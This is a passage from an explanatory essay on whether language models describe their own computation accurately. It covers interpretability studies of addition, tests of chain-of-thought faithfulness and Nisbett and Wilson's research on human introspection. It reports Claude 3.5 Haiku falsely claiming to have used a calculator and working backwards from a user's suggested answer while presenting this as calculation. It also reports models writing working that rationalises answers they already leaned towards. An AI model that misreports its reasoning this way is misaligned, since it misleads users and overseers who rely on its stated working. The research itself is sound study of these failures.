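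The result is also a problem for the simplest version of the alternative. If Llama 3 8B had an estimate near 578 and chose the closest number ending in 2, it would answer 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. It therefore seems to represent the tens digit more directly than through an estimate of the total. Haiku's answer of 98, when its estimate pointed to 88, raised a similar difficulty, though two models that both add without carrying can still do it differently.

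### Searching for the carry itself

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct as it added three-digit numbers. By layer 19 of 32, the probes could detect the carry in every column almost perfectly. Probes for the complete sum became reliable at about the same depth, though one would expect the carry to appear first if the model were using it to work out the sum. The carry probes may be picking up the sizes of the digits instead, and Yan does not equate the pattern with a human-defined algorithm.

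In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They wrote column addition as a causal model with a variable for the carry. On 17+25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If that carry is replaced with the carry from 30+47, which is 0, the answer should become 32. They then searched the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B for anything that behaved like this variable when they swapped it between sums. One of their methods, *distributed alignment search*, uses training to find the part of the activations that, when swapped, best produces the predicted answers.

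In Gemma, the results were no better than chance. In Llama, the best candidate for a carry variable produced the predicted answer 65% of the time. That figure overstates the success, because swapping the carry between two random sums should change nothing half the time, so swapping an irrelevant part of the activations would also get some cases right. On multiple-choice questions, the same method found a variable in Llama for the position of the right option, which worked in up to 91% of cases.

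Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the same Llama model and found the result of the addition after layer 18, where swaps worked 100% of the time. The method can find the sum in this model much more easily than a carry, so the failure is not a general weakness on arithmetic.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a non-linear way that these methods cannot capture. They also searched at only two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt, so they would have missed a carry encoded elsewhere.

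### A carry-like state in longer sums

A model that treats 95 as one token can produce the whole answer at once. Writing the answer digit by digit from the left is harder, because the first digit may depend on the columns to its right.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. A probe on the final layer identified the carry with 96.84% accuracy. The activations also clustered by carry, so the activations for a 3 reached without a carry differed from those for a 3 that included one.

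The researchers think that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down. For the column at position p, counting from the left, it is

Φ_p = r_(p+1)/10 + r_(p+2)/100 + …,

where each r is the total of a column further to the right, before any carries. In 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4+0.11=1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 1+3+1+1=6.

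If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, most of its mistakes should occur when the carry potential is close to a whole number, because a small error then changes the carry. The model's mistakes followed this pattern. It got 86.26% of digits right. Combining the true carry with the column total that a probe read from the model's activations raised accuracy to 96.0%, so faulty carries caused most of the mistakes.

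The paper's most direct test pushed the activations from a cluster with carry 1 towards one with carry 2, and the output changed from 4 to 5. This is not conclusive evidence that the direction represents a carry, because the first cluster contained cases the model answered with 4 and the second contained cases it answered with 5. At the final layer, moving from one to the other would favour 5 whether or not the direction represented a carry.

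Qwen3-4B still comes closer to carrying than any other general-purpose model discussed here. It appears to estimate the combined size of all the digits to the right, whereas a pupil carries a whole number from the next column. Its method partly resembles both column addition and Haiku's estimate. Models can also write the carry down, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) varies this written carry while keeping the rest of the sum fixed.

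### Small networks that do carry

Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, can learn to carry. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers only on three-digit addition. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of ten or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, attention passes this information to the next column, and the final MLP adds the 1.

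Kruthoff switched off the final MLP and confirmed that the networks use it to carry. In sums without a carry, the networks still got at least 90% of the digits right at every position. Where a digit needed a carried 1, accuracy fell to 14% or less, and adding 1 to the wrong digits by hand corrected them.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They tested each on a million questions, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes. Of those 29, the 27 that could add all contained the same basic circuit.

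These networks write the answer from the left, so they have to resolve chains of carries before writing the first digit. They classify a column as certain to produce a carry if its digits total 10 or more, certain not to if they total 8 or less, and uncertain if they total 9. In 555+448, the units total 13, so they produce a carry. The tens and hundreds both total 9, so each passes on a carry only if it receives one. The carry from the units therefore passes through both, and the network can write the leading 1 of 1003. In four representative networks, changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the digit that depended on it.

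If one of these networks could explain how it adds, "I added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens" would be roughly true, apart from the order of the steps. Haiku gave the same explanation, but it was probably false. So this explanation and a correct answer are not enough to show that a model used the procedure it describes.

Training probably explains much of the difference. The small networks received every digit as a separate token, and Quirke and colleagues added examples with long chains of carries to the training data. An exact carry matters less for a model trained mostly on short sums. Separate digits can't explain the whole difference, because Gemma 2 also receives numbers digit by digit and the MIB search found no carry in it.

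It is not clear how far these results extend to larger models. Kruthoff found similar attention patterns and groupings in three language models with 7 billion parameters, but calls the evidence only suggestive. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about frontier models.

### Which description is the right one

Several of these accounts concern the same family of models, and they are more compatible than their names suggest. One of the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fires when an even and an odd number are added, which gives an odd sum. The neuron is a heuristic for odd results, but it also helps to place the sum on the circle of period 2, which is part of an algorithm that adds remainders in parallel. It could also count as part of a units circuit, since the last digits alone decide whether a sum is odd. These descriptions can all be true because they describe the same neuron at the levels of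 neurons, representations and algorithms.

Baeumel and colleagues saw the same overlap in Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the hundreds circuit indicates that the first digit of the result is 9. Because it responds to results from 900 to 999, it also looks like a range heuristic.

The accounts conflict only where their predictions differ, and experiments can settle those conflicts. For example, swapping a digit should have different effects on a model that adds each column separately and one that picks the number closest to an estimate, as the choice between 572 and 582 showed.

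If we defined the carry as whatever remains after subtracting the original tens digits from the tens digit of the answer, every correct method of addition would involve carrying, and the word would no longer describe a method. For 36+59, the carry would be 9−(3+5)=1, so Haiku would count as carrying even though it combines a rough size with a last digit. So would someone who counts up 59 steps from 36 or looks up the sum in a printed table.

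Haiku's explanation made a stronger claim, that a 1 from the ones column went into the calculation of the tens. Mueller and colleagues use a standard that suits this claim better. Under this standard, an algorithm describes a model correctly if changing the algorithm's variables inside the model has the effects the algorithm predicts. Kruthoff's networks meet this standard for carrying. Llama 3.1 8B has not met it so far, and Qwen3-4B is a borderline case.

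The standard needs a limit on how complex a method may be used to search for a variable, because a complex enough formula could compute a carry from the last digits in any model that still represents them. If a future non-linear method finds a carry in Llama, researchers will have to show that later layers use it and that the method did not compute the carry from the digits.

### How secure the premise is

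Claude 3.5 Haiku probably did not carry when it added 36 and 59, but this has not been proven. Separate groups using different methods have found that other language models add short numbers by combining partial information about the result, and they have not identified a carry. These findings make it much less likely that Haiku's apparent procedure is an artefact of Anthropic's tools. The main remaining doubt is that a model may use two methods at once, so a hidden carry could contribute to the tens digit alongside the pathways that researchers have found.

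The premise that models misdescribe how they add is weaker for long sums and for models that write one digit at a time. If Qwen3-4B said it had carried while adding ten-digit numbers, it would be at least partly right. These studies tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, none of them a current frontier model.

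## Working written out before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying could not affect its answer, because the model had already given the sum as 95. When a model writes out its steps before answering, a false step may lead to a wrong answer.

Researchers can check two causal links in written working. The first runs from the internal computation to the text, and it holds if the model produced a written step by doing what the step describes. The second runs from the text to the answer, and it holds if a different step would have led to a different answer. Either link can hold without the other. A model may guess a number, present it as the result of a calculation and use it in every later line. It may also carry out the steps it describes but take the answer directly from its activations, in which case editing the text would not change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From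 Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call working "load-bearing" when its words constrain what the model goes on to write, and they distinguish this from an accurate account of the internal computation.

A mismatch is a break in the link from computation to text, which editing the text cannot reveal.

### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on three prompts for which it wrote working before its answer. One required the square root of 0.64, which can be found by taking the square root of 64 and dividing by 10 to get 0.8. The attribution graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its working indicated, so the researchers classed the working as faithful.

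The other two prompts required cos(23423), which the model cannot compute directly. With the angle in radians, a person would have to subtract 3,727 full turns of 2π, which leaves about 5.568, and then find its cosine, about 0.755. On the first of these prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. This was false, because it had no calculator. The graph also contained no trace of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making something up without regard for the truth.

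The researchers could not rule out a calculation missing from the graph, because their tools capture only part of the model's computation. The model may also have made an informed guess. The cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, so a model could favour certain digits.

On the last prompt, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the intermediate value, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph shows that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, through features for dividing by 5 and for 4/5 = 0.8, rather than from the angle. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a step towards it. A reader could easily miss this, because 0.8 is a reasonable rounding of the true cosine.

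Lindsey and colleagues checked this account by inhibiting each group of features in the original model, which weakened the features that depended on that group. Inhibiting the features for 4/5 = 0.8, or those that promote an 8, made the model less likely to continue with 8. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8, whereas actually computing the cosine would not have depended on the user's 4.

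They then varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's working ended at whatever answer the user supplied. When they added suggested answers to the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always found that the root of 64 was 8 and always reached the correct final answer. This test used only the model's text, and it shows that the user's suggestion controlled the cosine answer but not the square-root answer. Finding out how the model got from 4 to 0.8 required the graph.

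The evidence is strongest for the backward reasoning, where the researchers found a specific alternative to the stated procedure and changed the output by interfering with that alternative. They did not test whether the final 4 came from multiplying 0.8 by 5 or directly from the user's message, so the answer may or may not have depended on the false step. They also could not explain why the model attended to the suggested answer. They describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they knew in advance what they were looking for.

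Models also rationalise without a planted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found cases where the written working justified an answer the model already leaned towards. The paper gives preliminary evidence that this comes from implicit biases towards Yes or No. In its tests, the rate was 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 13% for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

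The user's 4 is a small example of a hint experiment, a method that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits to a 2023 study by Turpin and co-authors. Chen and co-authors followed in 2025 with *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young then gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and co-authors had reported, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the gap. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that working which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they found that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written steps. Hint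 experiments mostly count omissions, so they provide little evidence about whether the steps that do appear match the model's process. In the cosine case, the working would have been misleading even if it had mentioned the user's 4, because it presented 0.8 as a cosine when the model had divided 4 by 5.

### Corrupting a single step

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its written working. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, changed one step of the working, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. A wrong final answer suggests that the model used the changed step, while a correct one means that it either did not use the step or corrected the error.

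Changing a number or an operation in the working of Google's Gemma 2 9B on primary-school word problems led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. The model nearly always continued as if the error were not there. On harder multi-step arithmetic, changing numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation in their data to how difficult the task was for the model. But the kind of error also seems to matter, because inserting misleading sentences into the same sort of multi-step arithmetic caused far fewer wrong answers than changing numbers did. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less likely than Gemma to follow a corrupted step.

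A model that ignores a corrupted step may still have described its computation accurately, because it may have done the original sum internally, got the right result and disregarded the altered text. If the model follows an altered number, that shows only that it reads its working. Jia and Mu therefore make no claim about whether the working reflects the internal computation.

### Written carries in Olmo-3

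Multi-digit addition allows a closer comparison, because the correct carry for every column is known in advance and can be sought both in the activations and in the text. Niall Dalton made this comparison in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The study used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released the versions saved after each stage of its later training. Dalton compared three of these checkpoints:

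- The SFT checkpoint comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses.
- The DPO checkpoint comes after a further stage in which the model learns from a judge's preferences between responses.
- The final checkpoint comes after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

Each checkpoint added numbers of two, four and six digits, once giving only the answer and once writing out its steps. On problems where both responses finished, writing out the steps raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The SFT checkpoint's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1% and the DPO checkpoint's fell from 83.3% to 80.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. The models could evidently do most of these sums without writing out the steps. Simple recall is unlikely to explain their success on the longer sums. In the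 public data from the later training stages, Dalton found 76 of 98 two-digit test equations, but only one of the four-digit equations and none of the six-digit ones.

When Dalton asked the models to write the answer starting from its last digit, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final checkpoint and from 81.6% to 22.7% for the SFT checkpoint. This fits poorly with the idea that the models simply run column addition, which produces the last digit first. The drop may have other causes, since the format is unusual and the two conditions used different sums.

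#### Looking for the carry in the activations

Dalton trained probes on the SFT and final checkpoints to detect whether a column receives a carry. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over the model's 32 layers, next to the score from always guessing the more common value.

| Where the probe read the activations | Constant guess | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
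| Two-thirds of the way through the working | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

Dalton concludes that information about carries is present and that later training hardly changed how easily a probe can recover it. But the probes' scores are modest, and in the middle of the working they are close to those of a constant guess. Yan's probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct did much better, but Dalton trained each probe on fewer than 200 problems. Dalton also probed at a fixed point two-thirds of the way through, when different responses have reached different stages of the sum, so a low score there does not mean that the carry is missing when the model needs it.

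Dalton then tried to control the carry in three ways. The first was to push the activations along the direction a probe had learned. This moved the model toward the answer with the opposite carry no more than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did.

The second was distributed alignment search, which Mueller and colleagues had also used to look for a carry. Dalton used pairs of four-digit sums in which swapping the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Dalton's test was stricter than the one on which Mueller and colleagues reported 65% for Llama, because every swap had to change the answer, whereas about half of theirs should have left it unchanged.

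The third was activation patching, which copies activations from one problem to another. Dalton replaced the activations for the eight tokens just before a column's calculation with those from a sum that had the opposite carry. This never produced the predicted answer in any of the 64 pairs of sums.

Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over more of the network or encoded non-linearly, or that the interventions were in the wrong place. The model may also have been reading the carry from the text, since the prompts for the alignment search contained worked columns and a sentence stating the carry into the next column. In that case, changing the activations at one point would have had little effect, because later layers could still attend to that text.

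#### Exchanging the working

Influencing the answer through the text turned out to be much easier. Dalton took all the working that one checkpoint had written for a sum before the final answer, and had another checkpoint finish it. The table shows accuracy on 100 sums, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers.

| Checkpoint giving the answer | No working | Working by SFT | Working by final |
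|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Results depended more on which checkpoint wrote the working than on which one read it. A separate comparison of all three checkpoints on four-digit and six-digit sums showed the same pattern, and every checkpoint did best when it read the final checkpoint's working. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved what the model writes more than its ability to use what it reads.

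On these short sums, both checkpoints did best with no working, because they usually followed faulty working to a wrong answer. On ten sums that both could solve without working, the SFT checkpoint had written working that led to a wrong answer. When given that working, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, while the final checkpoint repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly.

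The difference between this result and Gemma's tendency to ignore errors in easy problems is probably due to how much of the working each model received. Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model redo the rest, while Dalton gave the checkpoints a complete faulty solution, which may already have contained the wrong total. Dalton does not establish whether the checkpoints calculated from the working, checked their answer against it or extracted a result from it.

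Unfinished working was even more disruptive. When Dalton stopped the working two-thirds of the way through and demanded an answer, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, on sums that the same checkpoints almost always solved from the question alone. The checkpoints may still have had the answer but written a partial result instead, because that is the natural thing to write next in a half-finished column calculation.

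#### Hiding the carry statements

Dalton also prevented the checkpoints from attending to particular statements in the working while leaving the rest visible. In the first version of this experiment, Dalton kept the text fixed and measured how much hiding a statement changed the model's predictions for the words that followed. Hiding statements that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", affected the DPO and final checkpoints more than the SFT checkpoint. Hiding a restatement of the problem had little effect on any of them. For subtraction, the checkpoints differed less in how much they relied on statements about borrowing.

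In the second version, the final checkpoint began the working and each checkpoint wrote its own continuation. Hiding only the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement. The model could still get the carry from the preceding statement, where the previous column had produced it. Dalton therefore hid both statements and compared the result with hiding a random pair.

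| Checkpoint | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

These figures are the shares of fully correct answers. When Dalton looked only at the digit in the affected column, the extra damage from hiding the carry statements was clear for the final checkpoint but within the margin of uncertainty for the SFT checkpoint. Hiding them also changed digits in other columns and made some responses less likely to finish, so losing the carry's value does not explain the whole effect.

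Still, the written carries influenced the answer, while no attempt to manipulate an internal carry worked reliably. When Olmo-3 writes "carry 1" and then uses the 1 in the next column, the statement is at least partly accurate about how it reached the total, unlike Haiku's account of 36+59.

### What a written carry leaves out

Researchers can also alter a carry directly in the text. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to write out long multiplication and then changed numbers in its working. In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The last digit gives 3×7=21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The next gives 9×7+2=65, so it writes 5, and the product is 59451. When the researchers changed the written carry from 2 to 4, the model used the new carry exactly as long multiplication requires. The second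 calculation became 63+4=67, so the model wrote 7 instead of 5 and gave 59471.

In another example, the model was multiplying 7967 by the 1 in 1000. The researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, and the next written digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the same product. They infer that it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1 instead of assembling the product from the digits it had just written, which was the procedure its working described. Such shortcuts were the most common reason an intervention failed.

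Even in the successful example, the altered carry shows only that the model used the number. It doesn't show how the model worked out that 3×7 is 21, or how it added 63 and 4. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give a general account of this gap. They describe generation as

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where S_k is the text so far, M is one run of the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. All the calculation takes place in M, and the text records only its output. Levy and colleagues therefore treat written working as a *state*, the information that the next run needs, rather than a log of what earlier runs did.

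Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to find each number is to multiply the earlier numbers in pairs and add the products, so that

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program that works like this needs every earlier number, and changing one of them would change the result. But another program could compute 42 from the previous number alone, as 14×18/6, and produce the same list, so the list doesn't show which rule a program used.

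Suppose a model writes "6+9=15, carry 1" and then "3+5+1=9". It might get the 15 from a memorised table, from features for size and last digit, or by rotation on circles like those found in Llama. In each case, it would write the same text and use the 1 in the same way in the next step. The working can therefore be correct about the carry from the ones to the tens without showing how the model did either addition.

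Dalton's study examined the model's internal state during one such step. The text was "6+8+1=15", where the added 1 was carried from the previous column. Just before the 15, Dalton applied the technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which links internal patterns to words the model is disposed to say. At layer 23 of 32 in the final checkpoint, the technique gave 14 a probability of 3.0% and the correct 15 a probability of 1.2%. The model may have added the two digits first and the carry in a later layer, an order the text does not specify. This is a single example, and the reading is approximate because the technique was calibrated on an earlier version of the model.

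Levy and colleagues go further, arguing that the model may not use the words in its working as a reader would understand them. A program could add 10 to every Catalan number it wrote down and subtract 10 again before using the number, and its working would be correct but misleading. Such a mismatch is possible in principle, but the multiplication example is evidence against it in the case of carries, because the model used a written 4 as a 4. The words around the numbers seem less important. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on working that contained only numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry", it multiplied about as well as before.

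They also compare a model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. The comparison fits because the text determines everything the next run can do, but it understates what the model can get from that text. Attention gives each run access to the activations at earlier positions, which can hold results that the model never wrote down. Written working may therefore omit whole steps as well as the details within them. The research organisation METR recommends a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which treats written working as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks rather than as a narrative of its reasoning.

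Researchers could run the same kind of test on 36+59. Claude 3.5 Haiku would write out the columns before answering, and the researchers would change the carried 1 to a 0 and check whether the answer became 85. If it did, "carried the 1" would accurately describe how the model reached 95, even if its features for rough size and last digit were still active within each written step.

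## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people's explanations of their own behaviour

People also misdescribe how they reached a decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed existing evidence of this and added their own experiments. In most of these experiments, the researchers changed a detail of a situation for some participants and not for others. If the two groups behaved differently, the detail had influenced them. The researchers also asked participants why they had behaved as they did, and compared the answers with the measured influence. Like planting hints in a language model's prompt, this method tests whether reports identify the factors that influenced behaviour, without observing the internal process.

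### Influences that people left out

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers tend to look at everything before deciding, which favours whatever they see last.

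In an older experiment, published in 1931, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Participants easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier then asked for a different one. When they were stuck, he wandered past and casually set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. When Maier asked how they had thought of the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me". One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of participants said that the swinging cord had helped.

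Some of that third may have been guessing. Before giving certain participants the real hint, Maier twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of these participants said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a placebo and been told it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks usually cause the same symptoms, so the researchers expected this group to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. The group accepted four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame. One typical explanation for tolerating so much was that the person had built radios as a teenager and got used to shocks.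 Only three of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer described the theory, participants typically agreed that many people probably reasoned that way, but said they had not.

The comparison between groups shows that the information about the pill had an effect, but not that people consciously or unconsciously blamed the pill, which is the researchers' theory of how the effect came about. Nisbett and Wilson accept this, but point out that the participants' explanations would still be wrong under any other theory, because they left out the pill.

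The researchers also tested whether people can tell what brought a word to mind. They had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, learning the pair raised the average frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

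When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third of the students said yes. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an *awareness ratio* for each target word:

awareness ratio = R / (C − U).

Here R is the number of students who reported an influence, C is the number who had learned the pair and gave the target answer, and U is an estimate of how many of those would have given it anyway. If 20 students who had learned "ocean–moon" said "Tide", and 10 would have said it anyway, the pair influenced about 10 of them, and the ratio would be 100% if 10 students reported an influence. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than were probably influenced.

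### Influences that people invented

Participants also named causes that had made no difference. In one study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In another, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission did not change the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

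People could even reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson filmed a teacher behaving warmly in one interview and coldly in another. Viewers of the cold interview disliked the teacher more, and they also gave lower ratings to his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said instead that these traits had made them dislike him.

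These studies do not show how often people misexplain themselves in ordinary life, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong. Even so, most of the details they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. The researchers had based these predictions on their own sense of what influences people, which was no more accurate than the participants'.

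### The thesis about causal theories

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to higher mental processes such as judgement, choice and problem solving. When asked why they did something, people apply a causal theory, a general belief about what leads to that kind of behaviour, and pick a cause that seems plausible, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour.

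Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping a car when the light changes. Others are assumptions people absorb from their culture or form from experience. If no theory fits, people may choose a cause because it resembles the effect. For example, a stocking's weave seems a more plausible reason to judge it good quality than its position on a table.

An explanation of this kind is correct when the theory behind it happens to fit the case. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will dislike the stranger and give the right reason. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and few other causes do. They do not regard even these reports as evidence that people observe their own mental processes.

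Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that this can make their explanations better than a stranger's. They distinguish this mental content from the process that produces it. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That thought was an intermediate result, and it did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

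### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with guesses by people who had read only a description of the situation, to find out whether participants had any special knowledge of themselves. Checking whether the reports were true would not have been enough, because people can use inside knowledge badly or guess correctly without it.

Outsiders' guesses closely resembled participants' reports. In the word-pair study, outsiders judged which pairs would affect which answers. Their judgements were positively correlated with the participants' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. Latané and Darley had found a similar pattern: people were less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders were present. Participants denied that the bystanders had influenced them, and outsiders predicted no influence.

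The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was physically attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed, then reported how each of these five details had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would affect their liking for that person.

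The table gives the correlations for each rating. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of figures rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The participants and the observers both did poorly on three of the four ratings. Both did very well on intelligence, even though the observers had never seen the file. The observers' guesses on this rating had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that intelligence would be an exception because people share clear ideas about what counts as evidence of it.

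Nisbett and Wilson propose that researchers should credit people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers who have a general description of the situation. A correct report is not evidence of privileged access if an observer could match it.

The experiment is less conclusive than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on just five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so a value such as 0.14 is very imprecise. Averaging also hides differences between participants. If one woman knew that the spilled coffee had affected her unusually strongly, her knowledge would not show in the group's average, although someone with privileged access should do better than an observer in such cases.

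*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that a close match between participants' and outsiders' answers could also reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the researcher wants. If both groups pick up the same cues, their answers will match whether or not participants have access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that such cues might explain some of the influences that people invented, and that shoppers might have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish.

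### Objections and replies

In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that the thesis was unfalsifiable, because it counted wrong reports as evidence against introspection and right ones as lucky applications of a theory. The observer control answers this objection, because Nisbett and Wilson predicted that participants would be no more accurate than observers, and an experiment could show otherwise. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistical tests, which is a harder objection to answer. When they reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They recommended that researchers study when, rather than whether, people have such access.

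Another problem is that each participant saw only one version of the situation. A shopper cannot know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, whereas the researchers can compare many shoppers. A stated reason may also be true even if it is not the one the experimenter was studying. In the word-pair study, the average frequency of the target answer rose from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave it after learning the pair would have given it anyway. A student who explained that he said "Tide" because his mother used it could have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some other factor may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated.

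Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of a report depends on what held the person's attention. People can generally report information that they are attending to or that is still in short-term memory, but they have to infer the answers to other questions. On this account, shoppers could not report the position effect because they had never considered position as a reason. The result would then be weak evidence about deliberate thinking, in which each step occupies a person's attention. Nisbett and Wilson had questioned people seconds or minutes afterwards. They acknowledged that their studies could not show that people would still be wrong if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a process or coached them in introspection.

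Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote White's 1987 verdict that Nisbett and Wilson's original proposal was untestable. His reasons were that researchers could not tell how much introspection had contributed to a report, and that nobody had drawn a firm line between process and content. They also credit White's 1988 review with documenting how the debate had stalled. White thought the proposal had shrunk to a simpler hypothesis, that information about what happens in the mind between a stimulus and a response does not make people's reports significantly more accurate. He found the tests of this hypothesis inconclusive and expected little from refining them. For studying language models, however, the simpler hypothesis has the advantage that researchers can test it without defining introspection.

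### Explaining a choice they did not make

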